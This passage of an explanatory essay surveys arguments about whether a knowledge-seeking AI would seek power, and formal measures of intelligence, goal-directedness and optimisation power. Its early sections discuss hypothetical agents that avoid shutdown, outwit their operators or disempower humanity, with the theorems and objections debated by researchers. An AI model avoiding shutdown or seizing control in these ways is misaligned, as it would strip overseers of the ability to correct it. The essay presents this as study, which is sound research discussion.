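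Empowerment is even less closely linked to curiosity, although Hayashi and Takahashi treat the pursuit of it as a form of curiosity. A knowledge-seeking agent pursues information rather than control. If it fully understands a room with a hundred switches, it has a lot of control there but nothing to learn. It can learn a great deal from a radio playing unfamiliar recordings, even though it has no control over what it hears.

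To argue that the agent would seek power, Hayashi and Takahashi rely on an example in which an agent chooses between a region with many possible actions and one with few, both with the same short-term reward. An empowerment-seeking agent prefers the region with more actions by definition, but this doesn't show that an information-seeking agent would too. It often would, since more actions usually allow more experiments, but then it would want control only as a means to knowledge.

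### How much power it would seek

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that arguments of this kind establish a danger to humanity. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates three claims. The weakest is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger one is that many agents would pursue power. The third, which would justify alarm, is that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

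His main target is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. It concerns an agent that moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward that depends on its current state. Turner and colleagues consider every way of shuffling the rewards among the states. If one action leads to more options than another, it is at least as likely to be the best choice for most shuffles. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, so most shuffles favour avoiding it.

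Thorstad makes three objections. First, avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, and the theorem doesn't connect the two. Second, designers might be able to remove the threat by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it might, for instance, count sheep. Since Dreamland offers many options, the theorem would now imply that most shuffles of the agent's values favour going there. If a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much the same, then counting states was never a good guide to what it would do. Third, an agent acts on the values it has, so one that values shutdown more than anything else will shut itself down, even if most shuffles of its values would favour staying on.

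These are good objections to predicting an unknown agent's behaviour by counting possible goals, but they are less reassuring about a knowledge-seeking agent, whose utility function is known. Dreamland would not attract it, because counting sheep would teach it nothing. A huge library might keep it busy, but only until it had read the books or found a better source outside. It also lacks the other values that stop Thorstad from robbing a bank.

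Thorstad also argues that capable systems will understand human morality well enough to avoid monstrous plans. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused on moral grounds. This is some evidence about language models, whose training exposes them to human values. An ideal knowledge-seeking agent could understand morality just as well, but would treat it as a fact about people that has no influence on its own goal.

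Thorstad's demand for an argument about the degree of power-seeking has not been met, since no one has proved that taking control from humanity would be the best way for a knowledge-seeking agent to learn. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. This is close to Musk's hope that people are worth keeping because they are interesting. It might be true in some worlds, but an agent's designers would need to know that it was true in theirs.

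### Investigating as a means

Musk's argument also depends on the system valuing knowledge for its own sake, which it doesn't need to do to investigate the world very well. Nate Soares, who works on AI safety, makes this point in *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. He distinguishes three things that people call curiosity: a pleasure that people value for its own sake, a drive that evolution gave them, and a set of behaviours that help them understand the world. A capable AI will probably need the behaviours, because it has to notice when something surprises it and keep investigating until it can explain what happened. But that doesn't mean it will enjoy investigating or value it as an end.

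*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes how a system could use calculation to do what curiosity does. It would estimate the value of information, or how much a new fact would help it achieve its other goals. Some discoveries are useful in ways that no one could foresee, such as finding treasure under an odd patch of soil. A system could learn from past cases that odd patches are sometimes worth investigating, and do so when it takes little effort.

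An agent of this kind stops investigating when more answers would no longer help it reach its goal. *If Anyone Builds It* imagines a superintelligence that wants only to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might spend a million years and a whole galaxy's resources trying every plausible recipe. It would then use everything else it could reach to make the best one over and over. During the first million years, an observer could easily mistake it for a very curious mind.

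The same page suggests that an AI with a curiosity drive might replace that drive with a more efficient calculation. This is plausible if the AI also has other goals, because chasing useless puzzles would interfere with them. It is less plausible for a pure knowledge-seeking agent, which has no other goals to protect. By Everitt and colleagues' reasoning, such an agent would change its methods only if doing so helped it learn more.

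The difference matters for a company that wants to build a curious AI. Training can reward a system for asking good questions and finding true answers, but the system could learn to do both as a means to some other goal. It would then study people only as long as that goal required it. If training produced a system that valued knowledge for its own sake, people's survival would still depend on whether the system learned more by keeping them alive than by doing anything else with them. Soares doubts that it would, and says that keeping humans around is not the most efficient way to satisfy a curiosity drive.

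## Scoring an agent whose goal is not fixed in advance

A knowledge-seeking agent could be clever enough to outwit its operators and still score close to zero on the Legg-Hutter measure, because it isn't trying to earn reward.

An evaluator can underrate any agent that has a goal of its own by scoring it on a different one. Suppose one machine makes paperclips and another makes staples, and both have learned to mine ore, build power stations and run factories. An evaluator who counted staples would give the first machine zero. The count would be accurate, but it wouldn't show that the machine lacks intelligence, because the machine never tried to make staples.

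The online post *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* calls for a measure that avoids this mistake, uses utility functions instead of rewards, and works even if the evaluator doesn't know the agent's utility function.

Scoring each agent on how well it achieves its stated goal would not be enough. Another post, *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, points out that very simple agents are optimal for some utility functions, and calls this the degeneracy problem. For example, a stone is optimal if the goal is to stay still. A good measure therefore has to give agents credit for achieving unusual goals but not trivially easy ones.

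### Reward as a test instrument

Legg and Hutter could reply that reward is only a way to run the test, like the food at the end of a rat's maze. They acknowledge that this method doesn't separate the ability to solve a task from the ability to find out what the task is.

Testing intelligence with rewards only works if the subject wants the reward. A rat that has just eaten may ignore a maze with food at the end, but an experimenter can wait until it is hungry or offer it something else. The Legg-Hutter measure has no such step, because it uses the same kind of numerical reward for every agent.

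An evaluator could try to reward a knowledge-seeking agent with information, for example by unlocking an unread record each time it wins a game of chess, so that it has a reason to play well. But the evaluator would need to know what the agent wants and what it has already learned, since a record the agent could predict would have no value to it. It is also unclear how many records would be as valuable to the agent as one unit of reward is to AIXI.

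A better defence is that the measure should apply to an agent's planning machinery, whatever its goal. AIXI and the ideal knowledge-seeking agent can have the same prior and planner and differ only in their utility functions. If an evaluator replaced the knowledge-seeking agent's utility function with reward, the result would be AIXI, which has the highest possible score.

This works for agents that have a separate utility function to replace, but not for a mouse's brain or a trained neural network whose goals and skills may depend on the same connections. The evaluator could retrain the network to seek reward, but that would produce a different agent, possibly with different abilities.

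### One utility for the whole future

Another approach keeps a fixed goal but removes the reward signal. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring score a program by what happens to the world after someone puts the program in it.

They start from the Legg-Hutter measure and limit the time and memory that an agent can use. They then move the agent's code and memory into the world, where other things can overwrite them. Finally, they let the world run the program too, so a falling anvil could now stop the agent's thinking as well as crush its sensors. The score of an initial program $\pi_1$ is

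$$V(\pi_1) = \mathbf{E}_\rho\left(\sum_{t=2}^{\infty} \gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t})\right).$$

Here $\rho$ is the evaluator's best model of how the world develops, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. The utility $u$ depends on $\pi_{1:t}$, the successive states of the part of the world that the evaluator watches. At first that part is just the program, which has a maximum length, but later it can be the entire world.

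Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a fixed rule. The program is the starting pattern in a small square of cells. One part of the pattern is its "heart", and the utility is 1 at each step while the heart is intact and 0 once it is gone. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart, so a pattern might have to detect and avoid them to get a high score.

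An evaluator who used this method to count paperclips would count the ones in the world, so a program would gain nothing by faking its own inputs. But the evaluator still chooses the goal, so this method could also misjudge the machine that makes paperclips. Orseau and Ring mention another possible utility, the number of live cells in the whole grid. A pattern that sacrificed its heart to fill the grid with live cells would score very well on that utility and badly on the first one.

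The fixed utility can also be too easy to satisfy. If no gliders ever come near, a square of four live cells stays the same forever and gets a perfect score. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* objects that the framework is too general without constraints on $\rho$. In this example, $\rho$ alone determines whether survival takes any skill.

The same post distinguishes two ways to calculate the expected utility. An evaluator can treat the program's presence as evidence about the world, or can imagine an intervention that puts it there regardless of the world's history. If sophisticated programs mostly appear in rich worlds, where any program would do well, the first method gives them credit for wealth they did nothing to create. The second method removes that credit, but it favours agents that do badly when someone else has predicted their choices and prepared for them.

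### Averaging over many utilities

If no single goal is fair to every agent, an evaluator might average an agent's score over all possible goals. Suppose an agent can produce either paperclips or staples. There are four utility functions that give each outcome a value of 0 or 1.

| What the utility function values | Paperclip maker | Staple maker | Agent that tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
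| Paperclips only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Staples only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three agents have the same average, and this is true of any policy in any environment. Let $P_\pi(h)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ produces history $h$, and let $w(u)$ be the weight of utility function $u$, with all the weights adding up to 1. The average score is

$$\sum_u w(u) \sum_h P_\pi(h)\,u(h) = \sum_h P_\pi(h)\,\bar u(h), \qquad \bar u(h) = \sum_u w(u)\,u(h).$$

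If there are finitely many histories and every way of assigning 0s and 1s to them has equal weight, each history $h$ has a value of 1 in half of the assignments, so its average value $\bar u(h)$ is 1/2. The probabilities of the histories under any policy add up to 1, so every policy scores 1/2.

Unequal weights break the tie, but only by bringing back a fixed goal, because the right-hand side of the equation replaces the many utilities with a single one, $\bar u$. If an evaluator gave a weight of 0.6 to valuing only paperclips and 0.4 to valuing only staples, the paperclip maker would score 0.6 and the staple maker 0.4, which amounts to deciding in advance that paperclips are worth more.

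*Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* suggests giving simpler utility functions more weight. But each utility $u$ has an opposite, $1-u$, which is almost as simple because its program only has to calculate $u$ and subtract it from 1. For any policy, the expected values of $u$ and $1-u$ add up to 1. If the two utilities in each pair had equal weight, every policy would again score 1/2. So the ranking would depend entirely on which utilities have slightly shorter programs than their opposites on the chosen reference machine.

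The Legg-Hutter measure averages over many goals, but the agent can see its reward, so it can learn to go left in an environment that rewards going left and right in one that rewards going right. When an evaluator instead averages over utilities that the agent never sees, the agent behaves the same way whichever utility the evaluator applies. Averaging can therefore separate good agents from bad ones only if the agents find out what the goal is and adopt it, which a knowledge-seeking agent doesn't do.

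### Rewards, punishments and free lunches

Alexander and Hutter's *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) shows what happens to agents that ignore reward. It allows rewards between −1 and 1, so environments can also punish. Each environment then has a dual, which is the same except that every reward has the opposite sign. An agent's dual acts as the agent would if it mistook rewards for punishments and vice versa.

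If an agent earns 0.3 in some environment, its dual earns −0.3 in the dual environment. Alexander and Hutter construct reference machines that give an environment and its dual equal weight. Every program on such a machine begins with an extra symbol that indicates whether to reverse the rewards. On these machines, the dual agent's score is always the negative of the original agent's.

An agent that ignores reward is its own dual, since changing the sign of the rewards doesn't change what it does. Its score must equal its own negative, so the score is zero. For example, an agent that always goes left might earn 0.3 in one environment by luck, but it loses 0.3 in that environment's dual.

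A knowledge-seeking agent might not ignore reward entirely, because it can learn from reward values. The result can still apply to it, though this is an inference from the theorem. Suppose the agent's prior gives each environment the same weight as its dual. If all the rewards in its history changed sign, each environment would swap probabilities with its dual, and every experiment would be as informative as before. If the agent also breaks ties in a fixed way, it makes the same choices in both cases, so it is its own dual and scores zero, the same as an agent that always goes left.

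Alexander and Hutter also consider taking the absolute value of the score. This would rank an agent that always earns the lowest possible reward as highly as one that always earns the highest, just as someone who gets every answer wrong on a true-or-false test must know the answers. They regard both versions as equally valid, with the ordinary score measuring performance and the absolute value measuring an agent's ability to push reward to an extreme. The version of AIXI that minimises reward would score highly under the absolute value, but the knowledge-seeking agent would still score zero.

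Even a reward-seeking agent can score the same as every other agent if the environments have no pattern to learn. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proves this for environments that are deterministic finite-state machines. He weights all machines with the same number of states equally, and includes only machines that never return to a state they have left.

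The proof pairs up machines that differ in only one entry, the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. An agent can't tell the two machines apart until it takes that action, so it is equally likely to take it in both. Afterwards it can't use what it learned about the entry, because the machine never returns to $s$. So at every step, each possible reward comes up equally often across all the machines. If the possible rewards are 0 and 1, every agent scores 0.5.

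Hibbard argues that the physical universe also never repeats a state, because some irreversible process is always happening somewhere. People can still learn because new situations resemble old ones. He concludes that a useful measure must give more weight to environments whose past helps predict their future. This weighting would separate agents that learn to earn reward from those that can't, but it would not help an agent that doesn't seek reward.

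### Why every policy is optimal for something

An evaluator could also work out what an agent wants by watching it, and then score it on that goal. But every policy is optimal for some reward function. For a deterministic policy $\pi$, one can define

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent's action is the one } \pi \text{ would take after this history,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

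The agent earns the full reward at every step if it follows $\pi$, and loses some whenever it departs from $\pi$. A policy that makes random choices is optimal if every action earns a reward of 1, because every policy is optimal for a constant reward. A stone therefore perfectly maximises a reward for behaving as stones do, and someone who loses every game of chess perfectly maximises a reward for making those exact moves.

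Strange beliefs can explain useless behaviour as well as strange goals can, since a badly chosen prior can make even AIXI stick to a useless policy. To learn anything from an agent's behaviour, an evaluator has to limit the goals and beliefs that can explain it.

### Comparing the policy with its goal

Goal-directed intelligence is a proposed measure that limits the possible goals by complexity. Under this measure, an intelligent agent has a goal that is simple to state but hard to achieve. Winning at chess is such a goal, because the rules fit on a page but playing well is difficult.

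The measure uses a complexity $C$ that includes computation, because description length alone can't capture this difference. "Play chess perfectly" completely describes the best policy, yet it is barely longer than the rules. $C$ adds up a program's length, the time and memory it takes to run, and the time and memory needed to prepare it beforehand, for example by training. It uses the logarithms of the times, and a weight converts each resource into bits.

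A policy $\pi$ has goal-directed intelligence of at least $g$ if there is some utility function $U$ and some prior $\zeta$ such that every policy $\pi'$ that does at least as well as $\pi$ satisfies

$$C(\pi') \ge D(\zeta_0\,\|\,\zeta) + C(U) + g.$$

"At least as well" means that $\pi'$ has at least as high an expected utility under $U$ and $\zeta$. The reference prior $\zeta_0$ gives more weight to simple environments, and the divergence $D(\zeta_0\,\|\,\zeta)$ penalises beliefs that differ from that prior. So $g$ measures how much more information it takes to achieve the goal than to state the goal and the beliefs.

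Suppose it takes 600 bits to state the goal of winning at chess and 50 to state the beliefs. If the shortest description of a policy that wins as often as the agent is 800 bits long, the agent has a $g$ of at least 150. The contrived goal of making exactly the agent's moves would take about as many bits to state as the policy itself, so it would give a $g$ of about zero. If doing nothing takes 5 bits to describe, a stone can't score more than 5 for any goal, because that 5-bit policy always does as well as the stone.

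An agent also gains little from pointless complexity. Suppose it digs holes in a random pattern it has memorised. A policy that dug no holes would achieve any simple goal just as well, and a goal that required the exact pattern would need a description as long as the pattern's.

However, the definition has a gap in how it penalises beliefs. The divergence is large when $\zeta$ gives too little weight to possibilities that have substantial weight in $\zeta_0$, but small when $\zeta$ only adds a new one. Let $\zeta$ be an even mixture of $\zeta_0$ and a world that punishes the agent forever if it ever departs from the pattern of holes. The penalty for this prior is at most 1 bit. With a penalty of only 10 bits, the punishing world can have a weight of about 99.9%. If the agent cares enough about the distant future, any policy that does as well must follow a long stretch of the pattern, so the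 digger can get a very high score for following a memorised list. An extra penalty for the length of the prior's description would probably close this gap, because a description of the punishing world has to include the pattern.

The measure is less sensitive than the Legg-Hutter measure to a change of reference machine. Its formula uses the lengths of the policy and the goal directly rather than as exponents, so a 10-bit interpreter can change each length by at most 10 bits.

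A knowledge-seeking agent should score well if its prior covers a limited set of environments, like the gridworld mazes. Its goal of reducing its uncertainty is then fairly simple to state, while planning the most informative experiments takes a lot of computation. With the universal prior, no program can calculate the agent's utility exactly, so $C(U)$ has no finite value and the agent doesn't fit the definition.

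A high score also doesn't show which goal the agent has. Two utility functions can have the same optimal policy, and an agent that makes paperclips and one that makes staples may both start by building power stations. Calculating $g$ is also impractical, because it requires comparing the agent with every policy that needs fewer resources, for every possible goal and prior.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

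*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which a computer can calculate for small problems. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that attributing goals to a system is justified when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. MEG measures how much attributing goals to the system improves those predictions.

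Calculating MEG for a known utility function takes three steps:

1. For each level of expected utility that the agent could reach, find the most random policy that reaches exactly that level. This policy assumes nothing about the agent beyond how well it does.
2. From all these policies, choose the one that best predicts what the agent actually does.
3. Measure how much better it predicts the agent's behaviour than random guessing would.

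As a formula, this is

$$\text{MEG}_u(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \mathbf{E}_\pi\left(\sum_D \left[\log \pi'(D \mid \text{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi'$ ranges over the policies from the first step, $D$ over the agent's decisions, and $|D|$ is the number of options in a decision. $\text{Pa}_D$ stands for whatever the decision depends on, such as what the agent can see.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that sees a piece of cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and runs one way or the other. Suppose it runs towards the cheese 80% of the time. The most random policy with that success rate also goes to the cheese 80% of the time, so it predicts the mouse as well as any policy can. It assigns the mouse's actions an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse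 that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69. These figures use natural logarithms. In bits, the two MEG values are 0.28 and 1.

The same calculation gives sensible results for some other mice.

| The mouse's behaviour | MEG for getting the cheese |
|---|---|
| Always runs to the cheese | 1 bit |
| Runs to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.28 bits |
| Chooses at random | 0 bits |
| Always runs left | 0 bits |
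| Always runs away from the cheese | 1 bit |

A mouse that always runs left is completely predictable, but assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help predict what it does. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the maximum score, because avoiding the cheese every time by accident is as unlikely as reaching it every time by accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that this mouse could get a negative score instead, but they leave the sign out for simplicity.

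The score provably stays the same if all the utilities double, and it is provably zero if the agent can't affect what it supposedly wants. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, because there are more opportunities to see evidence of a goal. For example, a mouse that makes ten choices between left and right can score up to 10 bits.

If the evaluator doesn't know the goal, MEG is the highest score for any utility function in some chosen set. The set can't include every utility function, because every deterministic policy would then get the maximum score under a utility function that rewards exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having the evaluator choose which variables the goal can be about, leaving out the agent's own actions. If the goal can only be about whether the mouse gets the cheese, only three possibilities matter: the mouse wants the cheese,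 wants to avoid it, or doesn't care.

The evaluator doesn't always have to look far ahead. If an agent's decisions can affect a distant outcome only through some nearer variables, its MEG for those variables is at least as high as for the outcome. An agent steering towards a result next week will therefore also appear to be steering towards something tomorrow.

### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tried MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right corner without stepping on the cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one square further up than it intended. The goal gives a reward of 10, the cliff −10, and every other square −1. They calculated two scores for each agent, one for this known reward and one for the best utility function over squares that a small neural network could find.

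The first experiment made the best policy worse by having it act at random between 10% and 90% of the time. Both scores fell towards zero as random actions became more common. The measure needed to pass this basic test because a mostly random agent doesn't seem to have a goal.

The second experiment made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four. The agents always followed the best policy, but their score for the known reward fell because more policies now did well, which made doing well weaker evidence of a goal. The score for an unknown utility stayed high because the agents went to the nearest goal squares, and the network could fit this behavior with a utility function that rewarded only those squares.

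These experiments show that MEG behaves as intended in a tiny world where a computer can work out the best policies. In a large world, that calculation may be intractable. An evaluator who can't find the best policies also can't recognise them, so a much better player's moves might look random.

A simple toy that rolled towards the smell of cheese would score 1 bit, the same as the perfect mouse. MEG measures whether a goal explains an agent's behaviour, not how hard the goal is to achieve, so it can't replace the Legg-Hutter measure by itself.

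The measure can also miss a goal that the evaluator didn't think of, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. A knowledge-seeking agent in a maze is probably an example. It visits a square, learns what is there and moves on, so no fixed ranking of the squares predicts its path well. The agent would score much higher if the evaluator tested goals that depend on what it has observed so far, but the evaluator would have to suspect that the agent was curious to try them.

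### Later work on goal-directedness

At least one measure before MEG was also based on Dennett's idea. According to MacDermott and colleagues, Orseau and others used Bayes's rule in 2018 to judge whether a system was an agent with a goal or "just a device". Orseau's group gave simpler utility functions a higher prior probability, which is another way to rule out contrived goals.

Later researchers applied the idea to language models. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a model a task, so the goal is known, and compares how well it does with how well it could do if it fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means it used them fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance. In a block-stacking task, suppose random choices produce a tower 10 cm high, and a model that measures blocks badly could build one of 30 cm at best. If it builds a 25 cm tower, it scores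 0.75, even if a better model could have reached 60 cm.

This measure deliberately separates effort from ability, so a weak model that does its best gets a full score. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that effort and ability diverged in the language models tested. But the measure needs a list of the relevant abilities and a goal set by the evaluator, so it would misjudge a model pursuing a different goal.

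The 2026 paper also cites a proof that behaviour reveals less about an agent's goals when the agent's picture of the world is wrong. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese might dislike it, or it might want the cheese and be mistaken about where the smell came from. An evaluator could tell which is true by looking inside the mouse's brain, or by changing its surroundings and watching what it did. MacDermott and colleagues suggest both approaches for AI systems, but say that research into the inner workings of neural networks is at an early stage.

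*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. This is true of MEG in the sense that the score depends on which variables the evaluator chooses. Two evaluators who both score the mouse on the cheese will still agree. If they score the knowledge-seeking agent only on the squares of a maze, they will also agree, but both will underestimate how goal-directed it is.

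## Measuring how far behaviour moves the world from its expected course

MEG can only detect goals that the evaluator thought to test. Effect-based measures try to avoid relying on goals by measuring how an agent's behaviour changes the world. The simplest compares what happens with the agent to what would have happened without it.

### Divergence from a baseline

The evaluator needs two probability distributions over the same outcomes. $P$ gives the probability of each outcome when the agent acts. $P_0$ is the baseline, the course the evaluator assumes the world would take without the agent. The score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them:

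$$D(P\,\|\,P_0) = \sum_s P(s)\log_2\frac{P(s)}{P_0(s)}.$$

An agent that makes no difference scores zero. One that guarantees an outcome whose baseline probability is 1/8 scores 3 bits, whether or not anyone wants that outcome. Swapping the two distributions would make the score infinite for any agent that rules out an outcome the baseline allows.

Suppose there are eight worlds, eight buttons and eight end states, with each set numbered from 0 to 7. In world $i$, pressing button $b$ leads to state $b+i$, wrapping around to 0 after 7. In world 6, for example, button 5 leads to state 3. The baseline presses a button at random, so every end state has a probability of 1/8 in every world.

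A jammed machine with no sensors always presses 0. An agent sees which world it is in and always works out what to press to reach state 3, such as 5 in world 6 or 2 in world 1. In any one world, both produce a single end state with certainty, so both score 3 bits and the measure cannot distinguish them.

### Pooling the worlds

An evaluator can tell the machine from the agent by recording the end states across all eight worlds and comparing the pooled results with the baseline. If the worlds are equally likely, the machine ends in each state one time in eight, just as the baseline does, and scores 0 bits. The agent always ends in state 3 and scores 3 bits.

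The evaluator has to record the end states rather than which buttons were pressed. The machine always presses the same button, while the agent presses a different one in each world, so pooling the button presses across worlds would give the machine 3 bits and the agent none.

The machine's missing 3 bits have become information about the world. With this baseline, the two ways of scoring differ by exactly the mutual information between the world $W$ and the end state $S$:

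$$\text{average score within worlds} = \text{pooled score} + I(W;S).$$

For the machine, this is 3 = 0 + 3, because its end state shows which world it was in. For the agent, it is 3 = 3 + 0, because its end state is the same in every world.

Pooling is therefore a poor way to score a knowledge-seeking agent. Suppose such an agent doesn't know which world it is in and can press one button. If it presses 0 and reaches state 5, it knows it is in world 5, so it gains 3 bits. Every other button would be equally informative. If the agent breaks ties by choosing the lowest number, it presses 0 in every world, like the jammed machine, and its pooled score is zero.

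A theorem from control theory explains why the steering agent needs to see its world. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Touchette and Lloyd consider a controller that reduces the entropy of a system, which means narrowing down the states it might end in. Open-loop control acts without observing the system, and closed-loop control observes it first. They prove that

$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C).$$

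Here $\Delta H_{\text{closed}}$ is the entropy that a closed-loop controller removes, $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is the most that open-loop control could remove, and $I(X;C)$ is the information the controller has about the system's state. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, states that each bit of information allows at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

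In the example, the system's initial state is the world's number, which has 3 bits of entropy. Pressing the same button in every state only shuffles the states, so open-loop control removes no entropy. An agent with a pooled score of 3 bits must therefore have at least 3 bits of information about its world. If an agent's sensor shows only whether the world's number is below 4, the agent can press 0 when it is and 4 when it isn't, which always leads to a state from 0 to 3. Its pooled score is then 1 bit, equal to the information it got from the sensor.

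Pooling stops working if one action has the same result in every world. Suppose someone adds a reset button that always leads to state 0. The baseline, which chooses among the nine buttons at random, then reaches state 0 with probability 2/9. A machine jammed on the reset button gets a pooled score of $\log_2(9/2)$, or 2.17 bits, without observing anything. The knowledge-seeking agent would learn nothing from the reset button, so it presses one of the others, learns which world it is in, and scores 0.04 bits.

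### The choice of baseline

The random presser is only one possible baseline. An evaluator could instead use a passive agent, which does as little as possible, or a world with no agent.

Suppose world $i$ starts in state $i$, so that pressing 0 changes nothing, and let the baseline be a passive agent that always presses 0. The machine jammed on 0 then scores zero in each world, which is reasonable. But the steering agent's score is infinite in seven of the eight worlds, because it reaches a state that the baseline never reaches. To keep the scores finite, the baseline has to give every outcome a nonzero probability. The table below assumes that the passive agent presses 0 with probability 0.93 and each other button with probability 0.01.

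| | Average within worlds, random baseline | Average within worlds, passive baseline | Pooled, either baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine jammed on 0 | 3 bits | 0.1 bits | 0 bits |
| Machine jammed on 1 | 3 bits | 6.6 bits | 0 bits |
| Agent that steers to state 3 | 3 bits | 5.8 bits | 3 bits |

The machine jammed on button 1 outscores the agent when both are measured against the passive baseline, because it always presses a button that the baseline rarely presses. The size of its score is also arbitrary, since it depends on how rarely the baseline presses that button. If the baseline pressed it one time in a million, the machine would score about 20 bits.

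The pooled scores are the same for both baselines only because the worlds are equally likely. If world 0 came up 93% of the time and the others 1% each, the machine jammed on 0 would usually end in state 0. Its pooled score would be 2.4 bits against the random baseline, although it changes nothing, and zero against a passive agent that always pressed 0.

Comparing the world with and without an agent requires deciding what would take the agent's place. Suppose a gardener keeps a lawn short. If the gardener had never existed, the owner might have hired someone else, and the lawn would be short anyway. Using the neighbours' forecast as the baseline doesn't work either. They know the gardener is reliable, so they expect a short lawn, and the gardener would count as having almost no effect. They would have to leave the gardener out of their forecast but keep the rain, which requires deciding in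 advance which part of the world is the agent.

The baseline also limits how large the measured effect can be. If an agent affects a later outcome only through its actions, the data processing inequality implies that the outcome can't diverge from the baseline more than the actions do. Suppose someone types a 1,000-bit program that transforms the world economy. If the baseline is random typing, the effect scores at most 1,000 bits, because random typing would produce the same program with probability $2^{-1000}$. This limit doesn't apply if the baseline is an idle keyboard.

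### Optimisation power

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed a measure that also uses improbability, but counts only improbably good outcomes. It requires the agent's preference ordering, which ranks the outcomes from best to worst, and some way to measure the size of a set of outcomes, such as counting them. The evaluator finds what fraction of all outcomes are at least as good as the one the agent achieved, and converts the fraction to bits. With baseline probabilities in place of a count, the optimisation power of outcome $x$ is

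$$\text{OP}(x) = -\log_2 P_0(\text{an outcome at least as good as } x).$$

The second-best outcome of eight equally likely ones is worth 2 bits, and a one-in-a-million result is worth 19.9 bits.

Suppose the steering agent prefers state 3 and is indifferent between the others. It then has 3 bits of optimisation power in every world, without any pooling. Under the same ranking, the jammed machine has 3 bits in world 3 and 0 bits in every other world, where all states are at least as good as the one it reaches. Its average is 0.375 bits, the same as for random pressing.

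This result is sensible, but it depends on the ranking. An evaluator who decided that the machine wanted state 0 in world 0, state 1 in world 1 and so on would give it 3 bits in every world. By the same reasoning, a stone would get a perfect score if the evaluator assumed it wanted to do whatever stones do. To use the measure fairly, the evaluator has to know what the agent prefers.

Optimisation power also depends on the choice of baseline. Yudkowsky's original method of counting outcomes amounts to comparing the result with an outcome picked at random. A summary reprinted in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* instead defines it by how improbable the result would be if the optimising process "were not present". These baselines can give very different answers. A random arrangement of a shop's stock would almost never leave every tin on its shelf, but with nobody in the shop the tins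 would stay where they were. *How to measure optimisation power* raises a similar objection, that it is unclear what a million random tries means. For a chess player, a try could be a random legal move or a random movement of the hand, and compared with random hand movements even a poor game would look like an extraordinary achievement.

An improbable result can also be easy to achieve. The comments on *Measuring Optimization Power* discuss a program that provably plays perfect checkers from the opening position. Playing checkers still takes optimisation power even though a program can do it reliably, because the measure depends on how rare good play is by chance, not on how hard it is to find. A program that looks up each move in a table therefore scores as high as one that works out the same moves.

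### Attempts to replace the ranking

Researchers have since tried to improve on the preference ordering, some by removing it and others by adding detail to it. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel argue that the measure should take in more of the agent's preferences. For example, the second-best of three outcomes should count for more if it is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. A utility function can express this difference, which a ranking leaves out.

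They consider measuring how much each outcome's utility exceeds that of the worst outcome. The evaluator calculates the extra utility expected under the baseline, finds the share that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, and converts that share to bits. This measure fails their own test because the worst outcome contributes no extra utility. With three outcomes, all the extra utility therefore comes from the best two, so the second-best always scores 0 bits.

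The score can also depend on an impossible outcome. Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 0, 5 and 10 and are equally likely at baseline. The best one supplies 10 of the 15 units of extra utility, so achieving it scores $\log_2(15/10)$, or 0.58 bits. If the evaluator adds an impossible outcome with a utility of minus one million, the three real outcomes become almost equally good by comparison, and achieving the best one scores 1.58 bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel say that adding such an outcome could make the score arbitrarily low. By their formula, it instead moves the score towards Yudkowsky's, but this still makes the utilities pointless.

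They also examine a method by John Wentworth that turns utilities into probabilities, and find that its bits are just units of utility. Doubling every utility doubles the number of bits, although it doesn't change what the agent would choose. They end the post without a measure they are happy with.

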